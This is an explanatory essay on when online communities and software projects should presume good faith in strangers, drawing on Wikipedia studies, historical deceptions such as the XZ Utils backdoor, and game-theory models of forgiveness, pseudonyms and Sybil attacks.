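Other kinds of welcome have mostly had disappointing results. J. Nathan Matias and colleagues tested ready-made greetings on 57,084 new accounts at the French Wikipedia and found no significant effect on whether people edited again, with or without an offer of help from a named mentor. *Welcome messages fail to improve newbie retention* (Bayer, 2021) reports that they suggested the Teahouse result might be a false positive, because of the multiple comparisons in that study. They also acknowledged that an invitation to a forum differs from a greeting. Newcomers loved an interactive tutorial called the Wikipedia Adventure, according to *Adventures in onboarding new users on Wikipedia*, but in a randomised test it made no difference to how much they went on to edit.

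*Increasing Participation in Peer Production Communities with the Newcomer Homepage* (Warncke-Wang et al., 2023) reports the largest trial, which covered 27 Wikipedias and about 244,000 newcomers. Some of the newcomers got a start page with suggested tasks, and slightly more of them made a first edit than those without the page. They were no more likely to stay, and they did not get more done, apparently because they did the suggested tasks instead of edits they would have made anyway.

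The most recent evidence comes from *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* (Zhou, Chen and Budak, 2026), a study of 34,073 newcomers to the English Wikipedia who wrote to a mentor between May 2021 and April 2026. About a quarter of their questions never got a reply. The researchers compared newcomers who received a reply with others who did not but who resembled them on 164 characteristics. In the next two weeks, 22 percent of those who received a reply edited an article, compared with an estimated 20 percent without one. The gap was about half as large when the researchers measured time from the same moment for both groups. Although the software assigns mentors at random, mentors' replies were not random, so some of even this small difference may come from mentors answering the more promising questions.

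Replies helped more when the newcomer had asked about rules and norms, by 3.4 percentage points. They made no detectable difference to people who didn't know what to work on. This fits the impression of raters who had sorted newcomers by hand a decade earlier, that most rejections of well-meaning people came from misunderstandings about Wikipedia's norms. A mentor can explain the specific norm a newcomer has misunderstood.

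Suspicion may still be harmful even though these effects are small. The experiments added a welcome but left the rest of Wikipedia as it was, so a newcomer who accepted an invitation to the Teahouse could still get a vandalism warning the same day. The 2026 study also doesn't update the two older figures that matter most here, the share of newcomers who mean well and the effect of a revert on those who do. Both figures date from before newcomers could use a language model to write their paragraphs.

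### The cost of asking for an account

A site can also put up a small barrier for everyone without accusing anybody. Wikipedians have repeatedly proposed requiring people to register before editing, since most vandalism comes from unregistered users. Hill and Shaw (2020), in *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, studied 136 wikis that did this, all hosted by Wikia (now Fandom), a company whose sites cover television series, games and other hobbies. They compared the eight weeks before each switch with the eight weeks after, adjusting for each wiki's existing trend.

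| Per week on a typical wiki | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts editing for the first time | 6.6 | 8.1 | +22% |
| Edits that somebody later reverted | 44 | 10 | −77% |
| Edits that nobody reverted | 617 | 409 | −34% |

A typical wiki lost about 208 acceptable edits a week while getting rid of 34 bad ones, or roughly six for one. An administrator watching for vandalism would still have been pleased, because reverted edits nearly disappeared on some of the quieter wikis and there were more new accounts.

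The ratio somewhat overstates the loss, because undoing vandalism is itself an edit, and a wiki with less vandalism needs fewer repairs. Even if every bad edit had needed a separate repair, the wiki would still have lost about five other edits for each bad one it avoided. Unreverted edits aren't necessarily good, especially on a hobby site with few people watching. But Hill and Shaw's stricter measure, which counts words by how long they survive later editing, fell even more, by 44 percent.

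People who already had accounts also made over a third fewer lasting edits. They only had to log in, so Hill and Shaw explain the drop by the loss of strangers' contributions, which had given regulars something to respond to, even when the contributions were poor. For example, a stranger might add a badly written line about a minor character, prompting a regular to rewrite the whole section.

The study has no comparison group of wikis that left editing open. If administrators tended to make the change during a temporary surge of visitors, some of the fall would have happened anyway. The results were also mixed, with acceptable edits falling on 86 wikis and rising on 50. A Wikimedia experiment had a similar result, however. According to *Value of IP Editing*, asking people to register before they edited, without requiring it, tripled registrations but cut overall productivity by 25 percent.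 Making it clearer that they could edit without an account reduced the loss to 15 percent.

### Which strangers get suspected

Patrollers cannot read every edit with equal care, so they rely on signs about the editor, such as a missing account or a missing user page. Most committed editors create a user page, which is a profile, early on. Patrollers can easily spot those who haven't because the software shows their names in red. In *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2020) asked whether patrollers would rely less on such signs if they also saw an automated assessment of the edit. They studied 23 Wikipedias between January 2019 and March 2020, where coloured dots marked edits that the scoring software ORES had rated as possibly damaging.

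The dots appear only above certain scores. An edit just over the line is almost the same as one just under it, so a jump in reverts at the line is probably due to the dot. These are the estimated chances of a revert on either side of the lowest line, labelled "maybe damaging":

| Who made the edit | Just below, no dot | Just above, dot |
|---|---|---|
| Someone without an account | 13.5% | 19.2% |
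| Someone with an account | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| With an account but no user page | 5.6% | 18.1% |
| With an account and a user page | 4.0% | 7.4% |

Among edits with similar scores and no dot, patrollers reverted those by people without an account about three times as often as those by people with one. TeBlunthuis and colleagues can't prove that the missing account caused the difference, because the edits may have differed in ways the score missed. But ORES tends to overrate the damage done by unregistered editors, which should have made the gap smaller.

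The dot narrowed the gap, which the researchers count as a gain in fairness, but it did so by making patrollers harder on everybody. They were hardest on registered editors without a user page, many of them newcomers. Established editors whose edits got the same dot were still fairly safe.

Harsher treatment might be justified if the extra reverts were correct. To check, the researchers counted how often a third person undid a revert. At the "likely damaging" line, the share of reverts undone fell slightly for unregistered editors, from about 3.1 to 2.8 percent, and showed no clear change for people without user pages. This test is lenient on patrollers, since a stranger's good edit counts as wrongly removed only if someone else notices and restores it.

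All of this predates late 2025, when the English Wikipedia began giving unregistered editors temporary accounts instead of publicly showing their IP addresses. Patrollers can still tell from the account names that these editors have not registered, so the old reason to look harder at them remains.

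## Where has the presumption failed?

Editors presume good faith until they have evidence against it, so someone who gives them none can keep the benefit of the presumption for years, even if he is planning harm. The vandal who worked his way through a county's towns lost it after six edits because all six were wrong in the same way. If he had spent a year correcting spelling and adding census tables before changing one town's population, an editor checking his contributions would have found a good record and taken the wrong figure for an honest mistake.

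Patience also works because volunteers have little time. Someone who cares about one page can work on it far more carefully than volunteers who look after six million pages can check it. Stanford's *Inauthentic Editing*, an analysis of attempts to influence politics through Wikipedia, calls this the "investment gap". Editors catch most hoaxes within an hour, so the cases below, which got past the ordinary checks, are unusual.

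### Three deceptions on Wikipedia

On 26 May 2005, someone without an account created a short Wikipedia article about John Seigenthaler, an American journalist who had once worked for Robert Kennedy. It falsely claimed that he had briefly been suspected of direct involvement in the assassinations of John and Robert Kennedy, and had then lived in the Soviet Union for thirteen years. It cited no source. Three days later, a volunteer corrected the spelling of "early" but changed nothing else.

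The accusation stayed up for about four months, until a friend told Seigenthaler about it and a colleague replaced the text. Copies on other websites lasted several weeks longer. Daniel Brandt, a critic of Wikipedia, traced the author's internet address to a delivery company in Nashville. Brian Chase, a manager there, admitted writing the article as a joke for a colleague.

The volunteer who fixed the spelling may have assumed the author meant well, or may not have thought about the author at all. Either way, presuming good motives didn't require anyone to leave the unsourced accusation in place. In December 2005 Wikipedia stopped people without accounts from creating articles, and editors adopted a stricter policy on biographies of living people. The first change would hardly have stopped Chase, who could have registered in a minute. The second was more useful because it gave editors grounds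 to remove an unsourced accusation without judging its author.

In the second case, editors believed what a colleague told them about himself. From 2005 an editor called Essjay presented himself as a professor of religion with doctorates in theology and canon law. He became an administrator. The New Yorker interviewed him and printed his claims in 2006, and in February 2007 Jimmy Wales appointed him to the Arbitration Committee, the panel that rules on editors' most serious disputes. Nobody had asked for proof, and Essjay was in fact Ryan Jordan, a 24-year-old with no advanced degree who had never taught.

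The deception lasted about two years. After Wikia hired Jordan in January 2007, he put his real name on his profile there. Other editors noticed the discrepancy, and Brandt reported it to the magazine. Wales at first defended the invented professor as a pseudonym, then asked Jordan to resign after learning that he had used the false credentials in arguments over articles. In one, Jordan defended citing *Catholicism for Dummies* by telling other editors that he often required it for his students.

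Jordan said he had lied to protect himself from harassment, and he may well have wanted the encyclopedia to succeed. If so, editors were right that he meant Wikipedia no harm, but wrong to take this as a reason to believe him. Wales proposed checking the credentials editors claimed, and the community rejected the idea. Florence Devouard, who chaired the Wikimedia Foundation, preferred to enforce the rules on citing sources, which apply to all editors whether or not their credentials are real.

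Zhemao, an editor of the Chinese Wikipedia, got away with inventing Russian history because hardly anyone checked the sources she cited. The novelist Yifan was browsing for ideas when he read about a silver mine in Kashin, a real town that never had such a mine. Some 30,000 slaves had supposedly worked it, and Moscow and Tver had supposedly fought over it for 180 years. In June 2022, Sixth Tone's *She Spent a Decade Writing Fake Russian History. Wikipedia Just Noticed* described how he grew suspicious. Russian articles on the period were shorter than the Chinese ones or did not exist, and a footnote about medieval mining cited a paper on automated mining in the 21st century.

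Zhemao had been inventing history since 2010. She had created 206 articles and contributed to hundreds more. She claimed to have a degree in Russian history and a diplomat father, but later admitted that she was a housewife with a high-school education. Editors had checked that her articles had references and were not obviously copied, but not whether the obscure books she cited supported what she wrote. Some of the books or editions did not exist. She also used at least four accounts, which made one another seem more credible.

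John Yip, a veteran editor, had given her an award for her work only months before Yifan's discovery. Slashdot's *A Bored Chinese Housewife Spent Years Falsifying Russian History On Wikipedia* reprints his later comment to Vice that her entries were good and so interconnected that they formed a system of their own. This made them harder to catch, since a reader who compared two articles would find that they agreed.

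Zhemao said in her apology that she couldn't follow the scholarly articles she was translating by machine, so she filled the gaps from her imagination and then wrote more articles to support the first ones. Editors banned her accounts and had deleted most of the invented articles by mid-June, but a month later they were still reviewing her other edits.

### A helpful stranger in open-source software

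Open-source projects publish their code and accept changes from volunteers, so they also have to deal with strangers who offer help. One such project is XZ Utils, a file-compression program included in many versions of the Linux operating system. Lasse Collin had for years been its unpaid maintainer, the person who decides which changes go in.

*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs what happened to Collin. In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless change. More followed, and they still look fine in retrospect. From April 2022 other strangers complained by email that Collin was too slow, and two of them urged him to hand the project over. Collin answered that he had long-term mental health problems, that this was a hobby and that Tan might take on a bigger role. Many of the complainers' addresses have never been found anywhere else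 on the internet, so they were probably fakes created to pressure him.

By the end of 2022, fourteen months after his first message, Tan could change the code directly. The Intercept (2024) reported that, as co-maintainer, he no longer needed anyone to approve his contributions. In February 2024 he added a backdoor, hidden code that would have let an attacker run commands on other people's computers without logging in. It reached test versions of several Linux systems before Andres Freund, a developer outside the project, discovered it about five weeks later and warned the public.

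Collin had presumed that someone who had spent months improving the program wanted it to work. He didn't know who Tan was, but that is normal among volunteers who meet online. Tan's early work apparently had nothing wrong with it, so a more suspicious maintainer would have found nothing there either. The pressure campaign offered better evidence of bad faith, because two strangers with apparently no other trace online were both asking for a change of maintainer. But an overworked volunteer had little reason to investigate what seemed to be ordinary dissatisfied users.

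Linux distributors began withdrawing the affected versions within a day of Freund's discovery, and Collin took back control of the project's web address. Xygeni's *XZ Backdoor Attack*, an account by a security company, reports that in August 2025 researchers still found the backdoor in a dozen downloadable copies of Debian, a version of Linux. Debian's team kept them online as historical artefacts. The account also reports that two open-source foundations had warned of similar attempts to take over other projects.

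### The experiment on Linux developers

In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota used false names to send deliberately flawed patches, or proposed code changes, to developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. They wanted to test whether the developers would notice the flaws, and did not ask for their consent. The researchers called these patches "hypocrite commits".

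The researchers sent five patches, according to a report by the Linux news site LWN quoted in destinyland's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*. Three contained real bugs, and reviewers rejected all three, though not always because of the bugs. A fourth was meant to be faulty, but the researchers had misunderstood the code and the change was valid. The fifth was an ordinary fix that they sent from the wrong account by mistake.

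The reviewers presumed that the patches were honest attempts to help, and in two cases they suggested ways to correct the mistakes. They did not learn the senders' real names or purpose until the researchers published a draft of their paper that November. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer, wrote in his slides for a talk, *Trust and the Linux development model* (2024), that the developers' process had worked, and then that they "got lucky". Three bugs are too few to show which is closer to the truth. It probably helped that reviewers had to judge the patches on the code, because the invented contributors had no track record like the one that let Tan bypass review.

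The experiment caused more trouble after the deception was over. In April 2021 another Minnesota developer sent some poor patches based on the output of an experimental tool. Kroah-Hartman suspected a further experiment, barred the university from contributing and proposed reverting 190 of its earlier changes. The developer turned out to have sent the new patches in good faith. Developers then reviewed more than 400 of the university's changes and found 349 correct. Another 39 needed new fixes, and later work had already corrected 25. The report on this review thanked 85 developers, according to a reader's comment under LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021).

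One of Kroah-Hartman's messages had said the university submitted its patches in "bad faith". Another developer objected that nobody at Minnesota had deceived anyone in 2021, and asked whether Linux owed the university an apology too. Kees Cook (2021), in *Re: Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*, replied that the wording should have distinguished deliberate flaws from accidental ones. The developers had some excuse for reacting harshly, since they did not yet know exactly which patches had been part of the experiment. But they withdrew the presumption of good faith from everyone at the university because a few people there had deceived them. The ban also applied to the university's email addresses, although the deceptive patches had been sent under invented identities.

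The developers kept the presumption afterwards. In its *Researcher Guidelines*, the Linux kernel community still expects everyone to take part in good faith. It says developers have consented only to "good faith contributions", so anyone who wants to experiment on them needs their explicit agreement. Researchers who send patches must also explain how they found the problem and how they tested the fix, which helps reviewers judge the patch even if the sender's motives are bad.

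### When people use the norm to silence complaints

The honest Minnesota developers deserved more benefit of the doubt than they got. But a norm that discourages unfair accusations can also discourage fair complaints. Molly White, a programmer and Wikipedia editor, argues that this happens on Wikipedia in *The use of "Assume Good Faith" to shut down discussions about sexism* (2019). Her example concerns Katie Bouman, one of the scientists behind the first direct image of a black hole.

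In April 2019, while internet trolls were counting Bouman's lines of code to argue that she deserved little credit, somebody proposed deleting her new Wikipedia biography. Editors overwhelmingly disagreed, and the discussion closed within two hours. A woman who had written many biographies of women then posted a screenshot of the discussion in a Facebook group about Wikipedia, with the caption "UNBELIEVABLE". Some members saw the proposal as sexist. Others asked what proof they had and told them to assume good faith.

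White considers the norm of assuming good faith important and accepts that most people are not knowingly sexist. She objects when people demand proof that hardly ever exists, such as an openly sexist remark, and treat its absence as a reason to drop the subject. Women who raise sexism then have to keep reassuring the men in the discussion that nobody is accusing them.

A good reply in the norm's defence is that it covers motives and leaves people free to criticise conduct. The Wikipedia essay *Assume the assumption of good faith* defines bad faith as a deliberate attempt to be unconstructive. In one example, Bill wonders whether a badly chosen "featured article" points to a problem in how Wikipedia selects them. Steve tells him to assume good faith because nobody is trying to sabotage the site. The essay says Steve is misusing the norm, since Bill has not accused anyone of doing anything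 on purpose. By the same reasoning, an editor can say that Wikipedia holds women's biographies to a higher standard without accusing anyone of intending it. The guideline also warns against citing the norm too aggressively.

This seems to be the right interpretation of the norm, and it means that the people who cited good faith in the Facebook group were mostly misapplying it. But it doesn't fully answer White. Saying that Bouman's sex influenced the person who proposed the deletion makes a claim about why he acted, even if he was unaware of the influence. Most people would take that as an accusation, however carefully phrased.

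Evidence is a harder problem, because a single deletion proposal nearly always has an innocent explanation. Here, someone might honestly have doubted that a junior member of a team of more than 200 needed her own article. If editors are biased, the bias may be visible only across many proposals by many people, not in any one diff or account's history. Anyone who demands proof case by case could miss a real pattern indefinitely.

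Editors could look for such a pattern by comparing how often they propose deleting articles about men and women with similar achievements. White doesn't provide this comparison. Her figure that 18 percent of biographies were about women doesn't establish the pattern, because it also reflects whom journalists and historians have written about. She shows how citing good faith can cut a discussion short, but we don't know whether sexism was behind this proposal.

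### How much a good record proves

Looking at more cases helps with bias, but a longer record can be more misleading when a patient deceiver has built it for others to see. A good record is evidence of good faith only to the extent that someone acting in bad faith would have been less likely to produce it.

Suppose 1,000 people offer to help maintain a program. Of these, 900 are honest and capable, 99 are honest but careless, and one is an attacker prepared to wait. The maintainer watches them for a year and keeps only those whose work is consistently good. This removes the 99 careless people and leaves 901, including the attacker. The risk of careless mistakes is gone, but the chance that a given helper is the attacker has risen slightly, from one in 1,000 to one in 901.

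Whether one in 901 is acceptable depends on what the person can do next. Trusting him is an excellent bet if the worst he can do is put a wrong number in an article, but a much poorer one if he can open a backdoor into thousands of computers. Tan earned trust with small repairs, where a mistake would have done little harm, and used it where a mistake could have done a great deal. Zhemao gained trust in a similar way but more gradually, since each accepted article made the next one easier to believe. Jordan's case is less similar because he invented his credentials rather than earning them, but he too used trust from one area to win arguments in another. Chase had no record at all, and succeeded because nobody asked for a source.

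The trust that Kroah-Hartman describes among kernel developers is vulnerable to the same tactic. He doesn't expect contributors always to get things right, but trusts "that you will be there to fix it when you get it wrong". This is a sensible test for honest people, who all make mistakes, but Tan would have passed it too. In March 2024, less than two weeks after planting the backdoor, he fixed what seems to have been a genuine bug in the program.

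A record is stronger evidence of good faith when it takes more effort to fake than the deception is worth. Hardly anyone would do two years of unpaid programming to falsify one town's population, so two years of good work should reassure an editor about a contributor's next edit. The same record should be less reassuring when the decision is whether to hand over a program that much of the internet relies on. This reasoning also assumes that a deceiver finds the preparation a burden. Zhemao spent more than ten years on hers, apparently because she was lonely and enjoyed it.

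Endorsements have the same weakness when nobody knows whether they are independent. Zhemao's supporting accounts were her own, and the people pressing Collin to share control were probably working with Tan. Both deceptions ended when somebody checked the work itself. Yifan, who only wanted material for a novel, followed one of Zhemao's footnotes, and Freund examined the program.

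## When is a cooperative default the better bet?

Yifan and Freund each exposed a deceiver by checking the work, but nobody can check everything that strangers offer. Checking takes time, and usually there is nothing wrong to find. Whether to let strangers act before anyone checks their work therefore depends on how long a check takes and how much harm it would prevent.

### A single meeting

Suppose a stranger offers a contribution to somebody who will never deal with him again. The recipient can accept it and sort out any trouble later, check it before accepting, or refuse it. A simple model of her choice needs four quantities:

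- q is the chance that the stranger is acting in bad faith.
- G is the value of a good contribution.
- H is the harm a bad contribution does before somebody catches and undoes it.
- v is the cost of a check, which for the moment never makes a mistake.

If she accepts first, she gains G when the stranger is honest and loses H when he isn't, for an average of (1 − q)G − qH. If she checks first, she gets only the good contributions, but each check subtracts v, for an average of (1 − q)G − v. If she refuses, she gets 0.

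Both averages contain (1 − q)G, so the value of good contributions doesn't affect the choice between accepting and checking. It affects only whether strangers are worth dealing with at all. Accepting first is better when qH is below v, that is, when the harm she can expect from not checking is smaller than the effort of a check.

The table below uses invented numbers: a 5 percent chance of bad faith, a value of 10 for a good contribution and a loss of 0.5 for a check.

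| Harm of a bad contribution | Accept first | Check first | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.4 | 9.0 | 0 |
| 100 | 4.5 | 9.0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −40.5 | 9.0 | 0 |

The stranger is as likely to be honest in the bottom row as in the top one, and only the harm differs. Checking is the better choice once the harm exceeds 10. Accepting unchecked still beats refusing up to a harm of 190. Beyond that, a recipient who can't check should refuse the stranger, even though the stranger is 95 percent likely to mean well.

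H is low on Wikipedia because an editor can undo a bad edit in seconds. When Halfaker and colleagues had newcomers' first edits rated, about one newcomer in five was not trying to help. With q at 0.2 and the other numbers from the top row, accepting first would still score slightly higher than checking first, 7.6 to 7.5. H can be much higher for the maintainer of a program like XZ Utils. Even if only one helper in 901 is an attacker, a check that lowers the payoff by 0.5 is worthwhile once the possible harm passes about 450. A backdoor into thousands of computers would do far more harm than that on any scale where a useful repair counts as 10.

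The same stranger can also deserve different answers to different requests. Suppose it costs the household's agent £2 worth of effort to confirm that the heating firm exists. If the most the owner can lose is the £80 deposit, paying without a check makes sense as long as fewer than one firm in 40 is crooked. If the firm also wants the front door code, and a burglary would cost £4,000, the limit falls to one in 2,000. The agent could reasonably pay the deposit at once and hold back the code, even though it thinks the firm is equally likely to be honest in both cases.

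Real checks make mistakes. A check that catches only half of the bad contributions prevents only half of the harm. Wrongly rejecting good contributions causes a less visible loss, which does depend on G. If the check in the example turned away 5 percent of honest strangers, it would lose another 0.475 on average. This would almost double the burden of checking, so the check would be worth making only when the harm exceeded 19.5. The loss would be greater still if the people turned away would have contributed again.

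### Meeting again

In the model so far, the stranger's conduct is fixed. But when two parties expect to meet again, how one responds today can change what the other does tomorrow. Game theorists usually study this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. In the usual version, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

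In a single round, a player scores more by defecting, whatever the other player does. Defecting gets 5 points instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. But if both defect, they get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

Over many rounds, a player can base each move on the other's previous one, so defecting now can be punished later. This works best if nobody knows which round will be the last. If the players know, both defect in the final round because there is no later round in which to punish them. Since they will defect then regardless, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

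At the end of the 1970s the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two tournaments in which computer programs that people had sent him played the repeated game, each against every other. The game theorist Anatol Rapoport won both with the simplest entry, "tit for tat", which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Axelrod called a program "nice" if it was never the first to defect. He thought tit for tat succeeded partly because it was nice, but also because it retaliated immediately, readily resumed cooperating, was simple and did not try to outscore its partner.

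A nice program cooperates with a stranger by default, without evidence, and stops only when given a reason. Tit for tat stops after a single defection, which is much less reason than Wikipedia requires. But it also resumes cooperating after a single good move, while a blocked vandal has to argue for being unblocked.

How much the tournaments prove depends on who entered them. According to Axelrod's *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980), entrants to the second tournament could learn from the results of the first. Many wrote programs that resembled tit for tat or cooperated well with it. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving code of all 63 programs running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. The programs cooperated in 75 percent of their moves on average. Tit for tat won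 about 63 percent of the repeats. Most of the rest went to a little-known program by Otto Borufsen, which could well have won the original tournament with slightly different luck.

The researchers then added 209 newer programs. Borufsen's program did best of the originals but came only 16th overall. A computer had tuned most of the leading programs by playing them against many opponents. These tuned programs cooperated with one another and seem to have gained their advantage by exploiting weaker players. Knight and colleagues prefer more conditional rules than Axelrod's, such as being nice when mistakes are rare or games are long, and cooperating about as often as the other players do on average.

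That last rule is hard for a stranger to follow, since he has to know the population before he can match it. He can't learn what it is like from the tournaments, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that results from the modern collection depend on which programs people contributed and which ones its maintainers accepted. Adding a thousand slightly different programs that nearly always cooperate would change which strategies succeed.

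Repetition makes cooperation possible among self-interested players, but they can just as easily get stuck defecting. Two players who use tit for tat are in equilibrium, meaning neither can do better by changing strategy alone, provided the future matters enough to them. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium. The folk theorem shows that there are equilibria with any amount of mutual cooperation, from none to all. One reason to care about defaults is that players who start by defecting may never find out that the other side would have cooperated.

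### Mistakes and forgiveness

Tit for tat has a serious weakness when players sometimes make mistakes, which game theorists call noise. Suppose two people both use it and one defects by accident. In the next round, the other retaliates, while the first goes back to cooperating because his partner has just cooperated. The first then retaliates in the round after that. They keep taking turns defecting, each getting 5 and 0 alternately, until another mistake either restores cooperation or leads both to defect constantly.

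In the long run, the two players spend equal time in each of the four combinations of moves, so each averages (3 + 1 + 5 + 0) ÷ 4, or 2.25 points a round. That is a quarter less than they would get without mistakes, and the same as they would get by choosing moves with a coin toss. If mistakes are rarer, the first one comes later, but the long-run average doesn't change as long as mistakes still happen. If each player slips once in a hundred moves, the first mistake comes after about 50 rounds on average.

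When Knight and colleagues added mistakes at this rate to Axelrod's second tournament, overall cooperation fell from 75 to 65 percent and tit for tat no longer won. Borufsen's program slipped too, to tenth place, but still finished ahead of tit for tat. It plays much like tit for tat but has ways to end cycles of retaliation. Every 25 moves, it also reviews the other player's record and starts defecting if that record looks random or mostly hostile.

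The remedy that has had the most attention is to forgive some defections at random. The mathematician Karl Sigmund and his former student Martin Nowak studied a strategy called "generous tit for tat", which always answers cooperation with cooperation and forgives one defection in three on average. If both players use it, a feud that starts with a mistake usually ends after a couple of retaliations.

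One in three is the highest rate at which a player can forgive defections without making it profitable to cheat her. Suppose someone defects against her once and then goes back to cooperating. He gains 2 points by defecting, because he gets 5 instead of 3. If she retaliates in the next round, he loses 3 points, because he gets 0 instead of 3. When she forgives a third of defections, she retaliates two times in three, so he loses 2 points on average, exactly as much as he gained. If she forgave more often, he would come out ahead.

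Someone who defects in every round is easier to deter. He gets 5 points when she forgives him and 1 when she doesn't, so he does worse than an honest player unless she forgives more than half the time. Per Molander, who worked out these limits in the 1980s, expressed the safe rate of forgiveness as the smaller of two numbers:

1 − (T − R) ÷ (R − S)  and  (R − P) ÷ (T − P)

T is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator (5), R is the payoff for mutual cooperation (3), P is the payoff for mutual defection (1) and S is the payoff for cooperating with a defector (0). The two numbers are then one third and one half, and the safe rate of forgiveness is the smaller, one third. If the gain from cheating rose from 2 points to 3, the safe rate would fall to zero.

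The randomness of the forgiveness also matters. "Tit for two tats", another lenient strategy, retaliates only after two defections in a row. Axelrod found that it would have won his first tournament if anyone had entered it, but it came 24th in the second. Discover's *Forgiveness Math* explains that other entrants had written programs to exploit this kind of leniency by defecting every other round. Such a program averages 4 points against tit for two tats, which never retaliates and averages 1.5. Against generous tit for tat, the same program averages exactly 3 points, the same as it would get by cooperating every round, because it can't predict which defections will go unpunished.

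In a 1991 simulation by Nowak and Sigmund, generous players became common only after strict ones had driven back the defectors. The population had 100 strategies that differed in how forgiving they were, and successful strategies spread from one generation to the next while unsuccessful ones shrank. Players who always defected initially took over, but the result reversed when Nowak and Sigmund made strict tit for tat one percent of the starting population. Defectors still dominated for about 100 generations, but once they had few players left to exploit, the strict retaliators recovered and drove them back. The generous players then displaced the strict ones.

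Generosity works well when mistakes are rare. As mistakes become more common, a player's moves reveal less about what he meant to do, and if half of all moves went wrong, the best response would be to defect every time. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes another way to cope with mistakes, by studying the other player more closely. In a tournament where one move in ten went wrong, tit for tat came sixth out of 21. It finished behind tit for two tats and two versions of a program that estimated how much its opponent's moves depended on its own. That program had done badly in Axelrod's tournaments, where no moves went wrong.

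Wikipedia's editors have versions of both remedies. Assuming good faith the first time keeps an honest mistake from starting a feud. Checking the account's other edits before assuming good faith a sixth time prevents the kind of exploitation that made tit for two tats do poorly.

### Strangers who can change their names

All of these strategies rely on players recognising a defector in the next round. On the internet they often can't, because the defector can easily open a new account. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied how much cooperation is still possible under these conditions.

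In one model, members of a large group meet in random pairs each round to play a prisoner's dilemma. After each round, a fixed share of them leave and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see what every name has done. If people can't change names, cooperation is easy to maintain. Players cooperate with newcomers and anyone in good standing, and defect for one round against anyone who misbehaved in the previous round.

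This no longer works if players can change their names whenever they like. A player can cheat, drop the name and return as a newcomer, with whom everybody cooperates. The whole group could respond by ending cooperation as soon as anybody cheats. In theory this deters all cheating, but one player who hit the wrong key would end cooperation for good. A milder version, in which everybody defects for a while and then cooperates again, fails in large groups because somebody makes a mistake in almost every round. Friedman and Resnick also note that such a rule may attract malicious players, since one person can cause so much disruption under it.

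The arrangement that does survive requires newcomers to "pay their dues". When a newcomer meets an established player, the newcomer cooperates and the established player is allowed to defect. Once the newcomer has accepted this, others treat him well. A cheat who changes his name has to pay his dues again, so he has less reason to cheat.

We can use Axelrod's payoffs to calculate how large a deterrent this is. In the simplest case, nearly everybody is established and newcomers always owe dues. Cheating a cooperative partner gains the cheat 2 points now. Coming back under a new name loses him 3 points in the next round, because he gets 0 instead of 3. After that he is established again. His discount factor is how much a point in the next round is worth to him today, allowing for the chance that he won't be there to collect it. The dues deter him if his discount factor is at least two-thirds,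 because the 3 points he would lose are then worth at least 2 points today.

Cheating is less tempting under Friedman and Resnick's own payoffs. A player gains 1 point by cheating and loses 2 points by returning as a newcomer, so the equivalent threshold is one half. Their only discount factor is the chance that a player stays for another round. They also let established players collect dues just often enough to make cheating unprofitable, which is a little under 60 percent of the time if a tenth of the players leave after each round.

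The paper's main result is that no stable pattern of behaviour does much better than treating newcomers badly, as long as new names are free, the group is large, people occasionally make mistakes and fewer than 30 percent leave after each round. When a tenth leave each round, the average player gets about 5 percent less than he would if everybody always cooperated, and when a quarter leave, about 14 percent less. Most of the loss arises because players can't tell honest newcomers from cheats who have come back under new names, and so treat both badly.

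Dues take milder forms outside the model. On eBay, sellers might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear but send goods to an established buyer at once. When people traded playing cards by mail, the trader without a reputation had to send his card first.

Starting newcomers on small tasks is another form of probation. Friedman and Resnick find it less efficient than dues because nobody benefits from what the newcomer forgoes, but their game has only one size of stake. Where a bad act could be ruinous, small tasks also limit H while the newcomer is still unknown, a benefit the model leaves out. They don't deter somebody as patient as Jia Tan, but they keep an impatient attacker away from anything important.

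The paper considers two ways to spare newcomers. One is to charge for names, but a fee large enough to deter a rich cheat may keep out honest people who are poor or only want to look around. The other is to let each person have one permanent name per community. A trusted intermediary would check each person's identity and certify a single name, using cryptography so that it never learned which name they took. A bad record would then stay with a person even though their identity was secret. People could still use throwaway names, but others would have good reason to distrust anyone who did.

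Wikipedia works even though a blocked vandal can start again under a new name, which seems to contradict this theory. It works because editors rely less on deterring bad edits than on undoing them. Players in Friedman and Resnick's game can't undo a bad move, so they have to remove the incentive to cheat, whereas Wikipedia's editors can tolerate some cheating because each act does so little harm. Where editors expect more trouble, they do impose dues on newcomers by semi-protecting a page, so that new accounts have to wait before editing it.

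A community where people can easily replace their names can therefore be generous to strangers if it can repair any damage they do. If it can't, it needs to charge dues, make names harder to replace, or check contributions before accepting them.

### One person behind many names

Free names also let one person use many at once. John Douceur, a researcher at Microsoft, described this problem in 2002 in *The Sybil Attack*, which gave it its name. The paper is about networks of computers with no central owner, which give the same job to several machines so that if one loses or alters the data, the others still have it. This protection disappears if the machines all belong to one attacker.

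The same thing can happen to anybody who asks for a second opinion. Suppose the household's agent asks three past customers about the heating firm and goes with the majority. If each has an independent 5 percent chance of lying, the chance that at least two lie is about 0.7 percent. But if there is a 5 percent chance that one dishonest person is behind all three names, the chance of a false majority is also 5 percent, and the agent gains nothing by asking the second and third. Zhemao's four accounts worked this way, and the strangers who pressured Lasse Collin probably did too.

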